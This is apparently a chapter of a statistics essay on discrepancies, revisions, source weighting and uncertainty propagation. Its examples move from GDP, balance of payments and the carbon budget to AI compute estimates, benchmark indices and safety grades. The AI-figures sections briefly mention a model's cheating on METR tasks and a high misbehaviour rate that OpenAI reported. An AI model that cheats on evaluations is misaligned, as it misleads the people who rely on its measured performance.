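The discrepancy also depends on which version of the data is used. The archived copy from August 2025 gives $245 billion for 2023 and $192 billion for 2024, or roughly 0.9% and 0.7% of GDP. The April 2026 version of the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Statistical discrepancy as a percentage of GDP* gives 1.2% and 1.0% for those years, and 0.7% for 2025. The 2022 figure went from about −0.3% to zero. The figures for 2022, 2023 and 2024 all rose by about 0.3 percentage points, which looks more like one change that affected several years than like separate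 corrections.

Revisions can also come quickly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the discrepancy for the first quarter of 2025 as $126 billion, or 0.4% of GDP, but a copy of the quarterly series in DBnomics' *Statistical discrepancy (line 24)*, retrieved on 27 June 2025, lists $76 billion. The first figure probably comes from BEA's May release, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics used elsewhere in the same article, and the second from the release a month later.

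A discrepancy gives a minimum for the error. If GDP and GDI differ by $300 billion, at least one is wrong by $150 billion or more. It doesn't give a maximum, because both totals can miss the same thing. If a customer pays a plumber in cash and neither reports it, the payment is missing from both spending and income, so the discrepancy doesn't change. The economist William Nordhaus calls a related difficulty the "two map problem": after all the revisions, the two measures still differ from each other and from the true level of output, which nobody can know.

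BEA also publishes the average of GDP and GDI. Whether averaging helps depends on how similar the two are in reliability. Even when it helps, the average can't replace GDP and GDI, because BEA sees no obvious way to divide it into components such as consumption or wages.

### International payments

The balance of payments records a country's transactions with the rest of the world, and each transaction has two entries. If a German company sells a machine abroad for $10 million, statisticians should record a $10 million export from customs data and a $10 million payment from bank data. If the buyer pays into an account that the statisticians don't know about, they record the export but not the payment.

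Balance of payments statisticians add up all the mismatches in their data and publish the total as a separate line, for decades called "net errors and omissions". The 2025 edition of the International Monetary Fund's balance of payments manual renames it "statistical discrepancy", the term national accountants already use. Sharing one term is an improvement, but the word "net" was a useful warning that errors can cancel out. If the statisticians miss a $10 million payment into the country and a $10 million payment out of it, the line is zero even though both errors remain.

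The same identity applies to the whole world. Countries' current accounts, which consist mostly of trade and investment income, should sum to zero, since every export is another country's import. They don't, partly because countries record the same shipment at different times and values, and partly because investors hide income from the tax authorities. International Monetary Fund publications give two figures for the 2024 sum, about $500 billion and $549.4 billion. The first may be a very coarse rounding of the second, or the two may come from different releases of the data. Readers could tell which if each figure had a release date beside it.

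European statisticians compare the balance of payments with the national accounts, since both should record the same cross-border transactions. Most EU countries made large coordinated revisions in September 2024 that should have removed the differences. CMFB's *National Accounts and Balance of Payments consistency*, a report by a committee of European statisticians and central bankers, found that substantial differences remained for some countries and caused considerable inconsistencies for the EU as a whole. The committee repeats the comparison regularly and presses the countries that contribute most to the gap. It couldn't do this if each country had quietly adjusted one set of accounts to match the other.

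### The carbon budget's imbalance

Climate scientists used to calculate one figure as a remainder, but now they publish the discrepancy instead. The Global Carbon Budget, an annual account by an international group of researchers, compares the carbon dioxide that people emit with the carbon that ends up in the atmosphere, the oceans, and the plants and soils on land. Carbon doesn't vanish, so emissions must equal the sum of the three.

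Carbon on land is the hardest to measure. Up to the 2016 edition, the researchers therefore calculated the land sink by subtracting the atmosphere's and the oceans' shares from emissions. Since the 2017 edition they have estimated it separately, with computer models of vegetation, and have printed what is left over as the "budget imbalance". The 2017 edition has these averages for 2007 to 2016, in billions of tonnes of carbon a year:

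| Item | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from fossil fuels and industry | 9.4 | 0.5 |
| Emissions from land-use change | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Growth in the atmosphere | 4.7 | 0.1 |
| Ocean sink | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Land sink, from models | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Budget imbalance | 0.6 | – |

With the old method, the land sink would have been 9.4 + 1.3 − 4.7 − 2.4 = 3.6, with a standard error of 1.0. The table would have balanced, and readers could not have seen that the vegetation models' estimate was 0.6 lower. The consistency test for 3.6 and 3.0 gives a ratio of about 0.5 if the errors are independent, so chance could easily explain the imbalance. The researchers interpreted it as a sign that they had overestimated emissions, underestimated the sinks, or both.

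Averaging over a decade also makes the budget appear to balance better than it does in individual years, because positive and negative imbalances partly cancel. A long-run imbalance near zero therefore doesn't mean that scientists can account for the carbon in any particular year.

### Least-squares balancing

A statistics office that wants its figures to add up has to decide how much to change each one. Richard Stone, David Champernowne and James Meade, who worked on Britain's wartime national accounts, proposed a formal method in *The Precision of National Income Estimates* (1942) that changes less reliable figures more.

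In a hypothetical country that neither trades nor stores steel, steelworks report a total output of 100 (standard error 2). Builders report using 60 (standard error 3), and manufacturers report using 48 (standard error 6). Reported use therefore totals 108, which is 8 more than reported output.

Call the balanced values T, A and B. The method picks the values that satisfy T = A + B and make this sum as small as possible:

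(T − 100)²/2² + (A − 60)²/3² + (B − 48)²/6²

Each term is the square of an adjustment, measured in standard errors, so moving the steelworks' total by 2 costs as much as moving the manufacturers' figure by 6. Minimising the sum under the constraint (with a Lagrange multiplier, k) shows that every figure moves by k times its variance, which is its squared standard error:

T = 100 + 4k, A = 60 − 9k, B = 48 − 36k

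The total rises and the parts fall, because the parts were too large for it. Putting these into T = A + B gives 100 + 4k = 108 − 45k, so k = 8/49, or about 0.16. The number 49 is the sum of the three variances, and each figure therefore closes a share of the gap equal to its share of that sum:

| Item | Measured | Variance | Share of the gap | Balanced | New standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
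| Total output | 100 | 4 | 8% | 100.7 | 1.9 |
| Builders | 60 | 9 | 18% | 58.5 | 2.7 |
| Manufacturers | 48 | 36 | 73% | 42.1 | 3.1 |

The balanced parts now sum to the total, apart from rounding. The standard error of the manufacturers' figure has fallen by almost half because balancing combines two estimates of it. One is the direct report of 48. The other is the total minus the builders' use, 100 − 60 = 40, with a standard error of √(4 + 9), or 3.6. The standard pooling formula, a precision-weighted average, combines 48 and 40 into 42.1. In this sense, least-squares balancing pools the direct report with a second estimate derived from the identity.

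The method needs a standard error for every item. In national accounts, statisticians have to judge many of these, because the figures come from tax records and company reports as well as samples. Only the relative sizes of the standard errors affect the balanced values, so an office that understates them all by half still gets 100.7, 58.5 and 42.1. But if it wrongly gives the manufacturers' figure the same standard error as the builders', which is 3, the results become 101.5, 56.7 and 44.7.

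Shared errors also change the answer. If the builders' and manufacturers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both groups filled in the same badly worded form, the formula has to include that correlation. The builders' figure then falls to 57.9 instead of 58.5. Offices seldom have good evidence on such correlations.

Least-squares balancing also assumes that the errors are random. Suppose the steelworks' and builders' figures were exactly right, and manufacturers really used 40 but counted 8 twice. Balancing corrects most of the manufacturers' error, but it also changes the two correct figures, moving the total to 100.7 and the builders' use to 58.5. A statistician who found the double counting would have corrected only the manufacturers' figure. Statistical offices therefore look for specific errors first and use a formula for the remaining discrepancy.

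The finished table does not show how much the formula changed the original numbers. If the manufacturers had reported 80 instead of 48, the gap would have been 40, almost six times its standard error of 7, and something would clearly have been wrong with the data. The method would still have produced a table that adds up, with 103.3, 52.7 and 50.6, and the same standard errors as before, 1.9, 2.7 and 3.1. As with pooling, the office therefore has to test for consistency before it adjusts the numbers, and it should keep the originals available.

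### Revisions on a timetable

Statistical offices publish early figures knowing that they will revise them. The United Nations defends this practice, arguing that revisions are not a sign of weakness and that some of the worst national accounts are those that nobody has changed for many years. If a new survey shows that earlier assumptions were wrong, the office should correct the whole series, because correcting only the latest year would create a jump that users could mistake for a real change in the economy.

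United Nations' *Communicating and Disseminating Macroeconomic Statistics*, another draft chapter for the 2025 edition, sets out common names for revisions, which it prefers to call updates:

| Type | What changes | Effect on the series |
|---|---|---|
| Routine update | More complete data arrive on schedule, or statisticians correct small errors | Recent periods change |
| Benchmark update | The office brings in its best and most complete data, for example from an economic census | Earlier estimates move to the new benchmark |
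| Comprehensive update | Definitions, classifications or methods change substantially | The series often breaks, and the office may recalculate earlier years |

In the draft's example, a statistical office first publishes GDP for the first quarter of 2023 in May of that year. It may revise the figure a month later as more data come in, in 2025 to match annual accounts, in 2026 after an economic census, and as late as 2030, when it adopts new international standards.

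The draft recommends a table with one row for each release and one column for each quarter. For example, the estimate for a single quarter might be 100 in the April release, 102 in May and 99 in June. An analyst who finds 102 in an old article can use the table to see that it came from the May release, so nobody needs to explain why it differs from 99.

A revision policy should also tell users when changes will come and why. Its main element is a fixed timetable, which shows that nobody chose the date of a revision to suit a government. Offices should announce large changes in advance and say roughly how large they will be, keep long revised series easy to find, and separate changes of definition from changes of data. They should also study their past revisions. If first estimates are consistently too low, the office can correct for this in the next one. The manual itself will also be revised,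 since the UN describes *System of National Accounts 2025* as a pre-edited version that a final one will replace.

### Manski's criticism

Agencies publish discrepancies and revisions, which show users that the figures contain errors, but they still report each headline figure as a single number. The economist Charles Manski criticised this in *Communicating Uncertainty in Official Economic Statistics* (2015). News coverage repeats the point estimates of GDP growth, household income and unemployment as if they were exact, and users who want to allow for error have to guess its size.

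Manski separates three kinds of uncertainty. Transitory uncertainty arises because early figures rest on incomplete data, and shrinks as the remaining data arrive. Permanent uncertainty comes from lasting defects in the data, such as missing answers from people who never respond to a survey. Conceptual uncertainty concerns what a statistic means, for example whether a seasonally adjusted unemployment rate measures what its users think it does. An agency that publishes only sampling errors leaves out most of this uncertainty.

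Peter van Bergeijk, an economist at Erasmus University Rotterdam, points out that the pioneers of national accounting openly reported estimates of their errors, while today's statistical offices rarely do. He also argues that better technology has not made the statistics more accurate overall, because economies have become harder to measure.

GDP combines many surveys with tax records, company accounts and assumptions, so no sampling formula gives its standard error. BEA instead publishes studies of its revisions, which help users judge how far an estimate might move. The average revision is 1.26 points, so a user who reads in the third estimate that the economy grew at an annual rate of 2% shouldn't be surprised if the figure is later revised to 0.7% or 3.3%.

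But revisions capture mainly the transitory part of the error. As the Bureau of Labor Statistics explains, BEA itself calls them only a "partial indicator of accuracy", since the latest estimate also contains errors of unknown size. A badly measured series that the office never revises would look perfect by this standard. The statistical discrepancy reveals some of the permanent error, at least where the two sides don't share it. Neither measure gives the probability that GDP fell in a particular quarter, which users often want to know. Manski's criticism therefore still applies, even though a realistic interval for GDP would require a good deal of judgement.

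### Which conventions suit AI figures

A statistical discrepancy line makes sense only when two estimates should be equal by definition, and few AI figures meet that condition. METR's estimates of 11.3 hours and 71 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol need not be equal, because METR handled cheating differently in each. Publishing the 59.7-hour difference as a statistical discrepancy would suggest a mistake, when the difference comes from the choice of rule. The same is true of differences between test scores from different harnesses and between incident counts from different databases. These figures belong in parallel series, each with its own definition, which is how ARC Prize reports results from its two harnesses.

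Computing capacity is the main exception, although the figure for "everyone else" is still calculated as a remainder, as the land sink used to be. Suppose a survey of cloud companies measured it directly and found 7 million H100 equivalents. Adding the five large developers' 6.1 million would bring the total for all users to 13.1 million. If 16 million were in operation worldwide, Epoch AI could publish a discrepancy of 2.9 million, and outsiders would see for the first time how closely the estimates agree.

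Even then, least-squares balancing would be premature, because the discrepancy depends on the assumed installation delay. With a delay of one quarter and invented standard errors of 2 million for the world total, 0.5 million for the five developers and 1.5 million for the survey, balancing would set the total at 14.2 million and raise the developers' figure slightly, to 6.2 million. With a delay of two quarters, the world total before balancing is 12 million, and the discrepancy changes from +2.9 million to −1.1 million. An error in the assumed delay is systematic, and balancing would spread it over estimates that don't depend on installation. It would be better to publish the discrepancy under both assumptions until someone has measured the delay.

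Every producer of AI figures could adopt a revision policy, because such a policy doesn't depend on an accounting identity. The AI Incident Database's back-filled entries are routine updates. Epoch AI sharply cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips after Amazon disclosed its volumes, and that revision resembles a benchmark update. The second version of FrontierMath is closest to a comprehensive update, and rerunning older models on it is equivalent to recalculating earlier years.

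Epoch AI publishes changelogs and gives 90% intervals for its estimates of chips, which most statistical offices don't do for GDP. It could add a timetable and, after a few more years, a study of its revisions to show how often later estimates fall outside the intervals it first published. The incident databases could publish a table of each year's count as it stood at earlier dates, so users can see how much the counts tend to change.

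## How much weight should each source get?

An analyst who wants one number from several estimates of the same target quantity usually chooses between four rules:

- Equal weights. The analyst takes the plain average.
- Inverse variance. This is the standard pooling formula, in which halving a figure's standard error quadruples its weight.
- Past accuracy. The formula is the same, but the errors come from how far off each producer's earlier figures turned out to be, not from what the producer states.
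- One source. The best figure gets all the weight and the others none.

Weighting by inverse variance works only if the sources state their errors honestly and completely. Weighting by past accuracy requires a long record of old figures and later, better values to compare them with. An estimate of a producer's error variance based on eight past errors is itself uncertain by about 50%. Equal weighting requires no information about the errors, but it ignores any the analyst has.

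### The best weight when errors are correlated

Take two unbiased figures with standard errors s₁ and s₂, whose errors have a correlation of r. If the first gets weight w and the second gets 1 − w, the squared standard error of the result is

V = w²s₁² + (1 − w)²s₂² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s₁·s₂

Plotted against w, V is a U-shaped curve, and its lowest point is where the slope is zero. Setting the derivative to zero and solving for w gives

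w = (s₂² − r·s₁·s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2·r·s₁·s₂)

*Is GDP or GDI a better measure of output?* (Greenaway-McGrevy, 2011) derives the same formula for US output. If the errors are independent, r is zero and the formula becomes the inverse-variance rule.

The earlier example had one figure of 100 with a standard error of 5 and another of 120 with a standard error of 8. The rules give:

| Rule | Weight on the first figure | Result | Standard error if r = 0 | Standard error if r = 0.5 |
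|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better source alone | 100% | 100 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Equal weights | 50% | 110 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Inverse variance | 72% | 105.6 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| Best weight for r = 0.5 | 90% | 102.0 | 4.6 | 4.9 |

If the errors are correlated and the analyst doesn't know it, inverse-variance weighting does slightly worse here than ignoring the second figure. (This pair also narrowly failed the consistency test, and a good choice of weights doesn't cure that.)

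When r equals s₁/s₂, here 0.625, the best weight on the first figure is 100%. When r is higher, the second figure gets a negative weight. With r at 0.8, the best estimate is 94.4, which is below both figures. This happens because the two producers tend to err in the same direction and the second errs by more, so a second figure well above the first suggests that both are too high. Few analysts know r well enough to act on this, so in such cases it is sensible to use the better source alone.

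An equal average beats the better source if V at w = ½ is smaller than s₁². Writing k for s₂/s₁, the condition is k² + 2rk − 3 < 0, or

k < √(3 + r²) − r

If the two sources' errors are independent, an equal average is more accurate than the better source alone as long as the worse source's standard error is less than about 1.73 times the better one's. This limit falls to about 1.30 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 1 if they are perfectly correlated, in which case averaging never helps.

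Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing capacity from spending and from power, and the results fall on both sides of this limit. For the end of 2024, the 90% interval from spending is 2.3 times as wide as the one from power, so an equal average would be worse than the power estimate even if the errors were independent. For the end of 2025, the ratio is about 1.35, so an equal average would be better than the power estimate if the errors are independent and slightly worse if their correlation is 0.5. Epoch AI therefore lost little precision, at worst, by using the power estimate alone.

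Small mistakes in the weights add little error, because the error changes slowly near the best weights. Greenaway-McGrevy tested this on US growth estimates, using the mean squared revision between the third estimate and the latest one. It was 6.54 with 50% of the weight on the product measure, 6.47 with 60% and 6.61 with 80%. Using the product measure alone gave 7.12, and the income measure alone gave 8.27.

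### Averaging the two measures of US output

Economists can check how averaging works in practice on US output, with its product-side measure (GDP) and its income-side measure (GDI). The Bureau of Labor Statistics compiled the results of four official reviews in January 2026. Each review gives the mean absolute revision, which is the average size of the change in annualised growth between the third estimate and the latest one, in percentage points:

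| Review | Product | Income | Income ÷ product | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1.12 | 1.33 | 1.19 | lowest of the three |
| 2018 (covers 1993–2013) | 1.25 | 1.49 | 1.19 | 1.07, lowest |
| 2021 | 1.35 | 1.68 | 1.24 | lowest of the three |
| 2024 (covers 1999–2022) | 1.26 | 1.91 | 1.52 | 1.29, above product |

In the 2024 review the ratio was 1.52, below the limit of 1.73 for independent errors, but the average still did worse than the product measure, probably because revisions to the two measures are correlated. If mean absolute revisions can substitute for standard errors, the figures imply a correlation of about 0.2 in the 2018 review and 0.3 in the 2024 review. With a correlation of 0.3 the limit is about 1.46, so the average should have done slightly worse.

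By the same arithmetic, the best weight on the product measure is about 61% for 1993–2013 and 77% for 1999–2022. An analyst could not have known the second number in advance, but one who had adopted the 60% that Greenaway-McGrevy recommended in 2011 would have had a mean revision of about 1.22 in the 2024 review, slightly better than with either the product measure or the equal average. This mildly supports weights based on past accuracy, but it is an easy test because his data, from 1983 to 2009, overlap with the review period.

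The four reviews contain 33 comparisons between earlier and later estimates, such as the first and second annual estimates. The average had the smallest revisions in 18 of them, the product measure had the smallest in 14, and the two tied in one. The income measure never came first. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that the result depended on how much the product and income measures differed in reliability. When their mean revisions differed by less than 0.4 points, the average did best in 15 of 19 comparisons. When they differed by more, the product measure did best in 11 of 14.

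The 33 comparisons provide much less evidence than 33 independent tests would, because the reviews cover overlapping years and each revision counts in several comparisons. The 0.4-point threshold suits these data but shouldn't be applied to other figures. A gap of 0.4 points matters more when revisions average 0.6 points than when they average 1.5, so the ratio of the errors is a better guide.

### Why small revisions do not prove accuracy

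Revisions show only part of the error, because they leave out mistakes that later data never correct. Averaging the two measures also makes revisions smaller almost automatically, because an upward revision to one can cancel a downward revision to the other.

If revisions removed most of the error, they should bring the two measures closer together. The Cleveland Fed checked this for every quarter from mid-1995 to the end of 2020 and found that revisions did not change the average size of the discrepancy. The discrepancy shrank in 57 of 102 quarters, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Its initial size also did not predict its size after revision.

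The more heavily revised measure can even be the more informative one. Greenaway-McGrevy used a statistical model to estimate true growth from the latest figures, then tested which early figures had predicted it. Early income figures helped predict it at every stage of revision. Early product figures added nothing statistically detectable until the third annual estimate, even though official statisticians base 86% of them on direct monthly or quarterly data, compared with 37% for income. The result isn't conclusive, because his "true growth" is itself an estimate from the same two measures. But setting weights by the completeness of the data, or by the size of revisions, would have favoured the early product figures, which did worse on this test.

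American official bodies have mostly avoided choosing one set of weights. The Council of Economic Advisers, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury track the product measure, the income measure and their average side by side. Reviews of revisions cover only past estimates, so nobody knows which of the three is most accurate now.

### GDPplus

A more ambitious alternative is to let a statistical model do the weighting. Aruoba, Diebold and colleagues (2013), in *Improving GDP Measurement*, treat true growth as a hidden quantity that they can only observe through two imperfect measures. Their model has three parts:

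- true growth this quarter = a constant + about 0.57 × true growth last quarter + a new shock
- product measure = true growth + an error
- income measure = true growth + another error

The errors in the two measures can be correlated. Aruoba and colleagues put the overlap between the measures at roughly 25%, and the overlap includes some of the most poorly measured items, such as housing services and government output.

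A procedure called the Kalman filter then works through the quarters in order. It predicts each quarter's growth from the previous quarter's, then moves the estimate part of the way towards the two new figures. In the main version of the model, the estimate moves by 0.59 of the gap between the income figure and the prediction, plus 0.23 of the gap between the product figure and the prediction. If the prediction is 2.5% and both figures are −1%, each figure is 3.5 points below the prediction, so the new estimate is 2.5 − 0.59 × 3.5 − 0.23 × 3.5, or about −0.4%.

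That estimate is higher than both of the measures it is based on. A weighted average with positive weights could not give this result, but the filter can, because it also uses earlier quarters. This happened in early 2014, when the two measures were almost identical and GDPplus was well above both, according to *The First Quarter US GDP Contraction* (Diebold, 2014). Two measures that agree can share an error, and the model allows for that. A reader who sees only the three numbers may still find the estimate hard to accept.

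The data alone cannot determine every part of the model. Very volatile true growth, with errors that partly offset its swings, would produce the same two published series as smoother growth with unrelated errors. Aruoba and colleagues therefore had to assume a ratio of the variance of true growth to the variance of the product measure, and they chose 0.80. As a check, they added the unemployment rate, which comes from a survey of households and should have unrelated errors, and got a ratio of 0.82. This result is reassuring only if the errors really are unrelated.

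The weights depend heavily on the choice of model. Aruoba and colleagues report that the weighted average closest to their estimate puts 29% on the product measure and 71% on income, while Greenaway-McGrevy puts 60% on product. Both used a Kalman filter on the same two measures, but they made different assumptions about how the errors relate to each other. Aruoba and colleagues also studied inflation-adjusted growth from 1960 to 2011, while Greenaway-McGrevy studied growth in current dollars from 1983 to 2009.

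The formula for V gives an equal average a standard error about 4% above the lowest possible with the error estimates of Aruoba and colleagues, and about 9% above it with Greenaway-McGrevy's. A weight of 29% on product would give a standard error about 70% above the minimum if Greenaway-McGrevy's estimates are right. Equal weights are close to the best choice under both models, which is a good reason to use them when experts disagree about which source is better.

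The Philadelphia Fed, a branch of the US central bank, publishes the model's estimates as GDPplus, and its *GDPplus Data Files* page links to the papers behind the method. Aruoba and colleagues want GDPplus to be the benchmark estimate of growth, published alongside the two measures.

### Overconfident, interested and duplicate sources

Inverse-variance weighting gives too much weight to sources that understate their errors. If the reported standard error of the 120 in the example were 4 instead of 8, its weight would rise from 28% to 61% and the combined figure from 105.6 to 112.2, with no new evidence. This is a risk with AI figures because producers decide what their errors include. An evaluator who reports only sampling error can gain weight just by running more attempts.

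The remedy is to estimate the systematic error as well and add its square to the squared sampling error before calculating weights. If two labs report sampling errors of 1 and 3 points, weighting by sampling error alone gives the first lab 90% of the weight. If the choice of harness could plausibly move either score by about 4 points, the total squared errors are 17 and 25, and the first lab's weight falls to 60%. The larger the systematic errors, the closer the weights are to equal. When sources differ by more than their stated errors can explain, statisticians can estimate the extra error, called dark uncertainty, from the spread between the sources.

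Developers have an interest in their own figures, and giving those figures less weight is a poor way to correct for bias. If a developer's score is 6 points too high and gets half the weight, the combined score is still 3 points too high. An analyst who knows the size of the bias should subtract it, and one who knows only its direction can treat the figure as an upper or lower bound. For example, OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity can be treated as a lower bound, since OpenAI wanted its rival to look small.

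A developer's stake in a result doesn't prove that its figure is biased. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, OpenAI's scores for its own models were slightly lower than those Artificial Analysis obtained with a generic harness. An unflattering figure isn't necessarily unbiased either. OpenAI published its high misbehaviour rate for GPT-5.6 Sol when it launched Sol's successor, whose much lower rate looks better by comparison. If an independent evaluator has measured the same thing, it is usually right to rely on that result and use the developer's as a check. A figure from a test that only the developer can run, such as one with safeguards off, should be reported separately and attributed to the developer.

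Counting repeated figures separately gives the original measurement too much weight. Suppose a developer announces a score of 70%, four news outlets repeat it, and one outside lab gets 60%. Averaging the six documents gives 68%, while averaging the two tests gives 65%. The analyst should trace each figure to its original measurement and count each measurement once. Our World in Data's chart of AI incidents republishes the AI Incident Database's counts and adds no evidence to them.

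Partly dependent sources are harder to handle. If n figures have equal standard errors and every pair has a correlation of r, averaging them is as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

independent figures. Ten estimates with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand would be worth less than two. Ten compute estimates that all start from the same guess about Nvidia's prices may therefore tell us hardly more than one or two would.

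Several figures calculated from one dataset count as one source. METR's time horizons of 11.3 and 71 hours for Sol come from the same attempts, scored under different rules for cheating. Their average, about 41 hours, does not correspond to any rule, and changing the weights would not make it meaningful, so whoever uses the figures has to decide which rule fits the question.

### Judgemental quality weights

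Stated errors and track records leave out much of what an expert knows about a source, so some analysts score each source for quality and use the scores as weights. They might give 5 points to an evaluator that publishes its full configuration and 2 to one that doesn't.

There is a reasonable case for using judgement to set the weights. An evaluator's documentation, independence and experience all affect how far off its figures are likely to be, and none of them appear in a standard error. Choosing equal weights also means judging that all the sources are equally good, and choosing inverse-variance weights means judging that the stated errors are complete. National statisticians routinely use judgement to decide which total should carry the discrepancy. New AI evaluators seldom have a track record, so judgement may be the only basis for weighting their figures.

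The main objection is that quality points have no natural relation to error. A source with 4 points gets twice the weight of one with 2, which is right only if its error variance is half as large, and nobody has shown that. Two careful experts can score the same sources differently and get different results. An analyst who can see the figures while scoring can mark down a source they dislike, perhaps without noticing. Plausible signs of quality can mislead, as the completeness of the early US product data did in Greenaway-McGrevy's test.

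Subjective quality scores can be replaced with estimates of error that can be tested. "This harness could shift the score by 4 points" is as much a judgement as "3 out of 5", but it goes straight into the variance formula, and somebody can check it by running a second harness. Judgement also works better for deciding whether to exclude a source than for fine-tuning its weight, since moving a weight from 50% to 60% rarely matters but cutting it to zero often does. Anyone who uses quality scores should set them before looking at the figures and report the equally weighted result next to the weighted one.

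### Weights in an index of different quantities

The weights so far combine estimates of one quantity. That quantity has a true value, so some weights are better than others, even if nobody knows which. A composite index instead combines different quantities, such as a company's transparency and its security, into one score. No measurement can show that transparency deserves 30% of the total, because that weight is a judgment about how much transparency matters.

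The Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the standard guide to such indices. It treats weights as value judgements and explains that in a weighted sum they act as exchange rates. If transparency has a weight of 20% and security 40%, a company can make up for losing one point on security by gaining two on transparency. People who choose weights to express importance often don't realise they are agreeing to this trade.

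The handbook also warns that equal weighting is still a form of weighting. If an index averages ten indicators equally and six of them concern transparency, transparency makes up 60% of the score. Including highly correlated indicators can count the same thing twice. Correlation affects only the precision of an average of several estimates of one quantity, but it can change what an index score means.

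### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI assumes that each model has a single underlying capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Fitting all the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses together allows comparisons between models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests. The scale is arbitrary, so a 10-point rise is meaningful only relative to other differences on the index.

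The benchmarks' weights come from the curve rather than being set by hand. Capability has the largest effect on the expected score near 50%, and about one-ninth of that effect near 97%. With a least-squares fit and equally steep curves, one extra point on a nearly solved benchmark therefore moves the index about one-ninth as much as one extra point on a half-solved one. This is sensible, because small differences near the top of a test are weak evidence of ability.

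The index is more like GDPplus than a table of grades, because it treats the benchmarks as imperfect measures of one hidden quantity. How well this works depends on whether models differ along one dimension. Suppose a suite has three coding benchmarks and one mathematics benchmark, all equally difficult and equally steep. Model P scores 80% on each coding benchmark and 40% in mathematics, while model Q scores 65% and 75%. The fit then ranks models by their average score, which puts P ahead by 70% to 67.5%. With one benchmark of each kind, Q would lead by 70% to 60%. The choice of benchmarks therefore decides the ranking in this example, even though no one explicitly assigned weights.

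A capability index also isn't a safety score. A higher number can mean a more useful model, a more dangerous one, or both.

### A graded safety index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which outside experts give AI companies letter grades. The grades cover areas such as risk assessment, information sharing and preparation for extreme risks, and each company also gets an overall grade. An invented index of this kind, with three areas and grades from A (4 points) to F (0), shows how much the ranking can depend on the weights:

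| Company | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Extreme risks | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | B (3) | A (4) | F (0) | 2.33 |
| Birch | B (3) | C (2) | D (1) | 2.00 |
| Cedar | C (2) | D (1) | F (0) | 1.00 |

Alder leads with equal weights. If extreme risks count for half and the other two areas for a quarter each, Alder and Birch tie at 1.75. At 60% for extreme risks and 20% for each of the others, Birch leads by 1.6 to 1.4. Alder leads whenever extreme risks have less than twice the weight of information sharing. If someone drew the three weights at random, with every combination equally likely, Alder would lead two times in three.

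Cedar's position depends much less on the weights. Birch has a better grade in every area, so Cedar ranks below Birch whatever the weights are. Cedar also ranks below Alder unless extreme risks get all the weight. Checking for such cases takes a minute and doesn't require people to agree about values.

The method of combining scores can matter as much as the weights. A weighted sum lets Alder's openness compensate for its F on extreme risks. The handbook describes geometric averaging as an alternative that penalises uneven results. This method multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, which gives Birch 1.8 and Alder zero. Many people would find zero too harsh for a company with an A and a B, but others would say that publishing good documents shouldn't offset having no plan for a catastrophe. Converting letters to numbers is also a choice, because it makes the step from F to D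 worth as much as the step from B to A.

The handbook recommends rerunning an index with other defensible weights, indicators and aggregation methods, and reporting how far each rank moves. For the invented index, a publisher could report that Alder and Birch each place first or second depending on the weights, and that Cedar places third under any weighted sum that gives all three areas some weight. Readers who care most about extreme risks would then know to look at the column for those risks instead of the overall grade.

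## How wide should the uncertainty on a combined figure be?

Whenever an analyst adds, multiplies or averages figures, their errors combine too. Working out the error of the result is called uncertainty propagation. For a sum of two figures with standard errors s₁ and s₂, whose errors have a correlation of r, the squared standard error is

s² = s₁² + s₂² + 2·r·s₁·s₂

If the errors are independent, their correlation r is 0 and the errors partly cancel, because one figure is often too high when the other is too low. If the errors are completely shared, r is 1 and the standard errors add up.

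### Adding up four companies' computing capacity

Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, in millions of H100 equivalents, show how much the correlation matters:

| Developer | Estimate | 90% interval | Half the interval's width |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 0.47 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 0.77 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 0.44 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 0.52 |
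| Total | 5.51 | – | 1.1 if errors are independent, 2.2 if fully shared |

Each half-width is about 1.65 standard errors, so half-widths combine the way standard errors do. The combined half-width is the square root of 0.47² + 0.77² + 0.44² + 0.52² if the errors are independent, and the sum of the four half-widths if they are fully shared.

The right width lies somewhere between the two. Epoch AI assumes the same range of delays between the sale and first use of a chip for OpenAI, Google and Meta. If chips take longer to install than it assumes, all three estimates are too high. Epoch AI also takes the mix of Nvidia chips in Anthropic's fleet from its OpenAI model. With a correlation of 0.3 between every pair of developers, the half-width would be about 1.5 million, but nobody has measured the correlation. Some errors may offset each other. If Epoch AI has credited Google with Nvidia chips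 that Meta bought, Google's estimate is too high, Meta's is too low, and the total hardly changes.

The formula treats every interval as symmetric, but most of these are not. The top of DeepMind's interval is 0.97 million above the estimate, while the bottom is 0.57 million below it. Simulation avoids this problem. A computer draws a random value for each developer, adds the four values, and repeats this many thousands of times. The interval is the middle 90% of the totals. If the errors are independent, the total is about 5.6 million, with an interval of roughly 4.6 to 6.9 million. If the errors are fully shared, all four values reach the bottom of their intervals in the same draws, so the ends of the intervals add up and the range is 3.7 to 8.1 million.

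To simulate errors that are only partly shared, the analyst draws each shared input, such as the installation delay, once per round and uses it for every developer. Simulation can also handle possibilities that don't fit a bell curve. For example, Epoch AI gives a 25% chance that none of the capacity Meta had rented was running at the end of 2025, so a quarter of Epoch's draws add nothing for that capacity. In *Titanic overconfidence*, a paper on measurement in chip manufacturing, Dixson, Pintar and colleagues (2026) recommend simulation but advise comparing the result with the formula's. A large difference can reveal a programming error or an input with a very lopsided distribution.

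### Products and ratios

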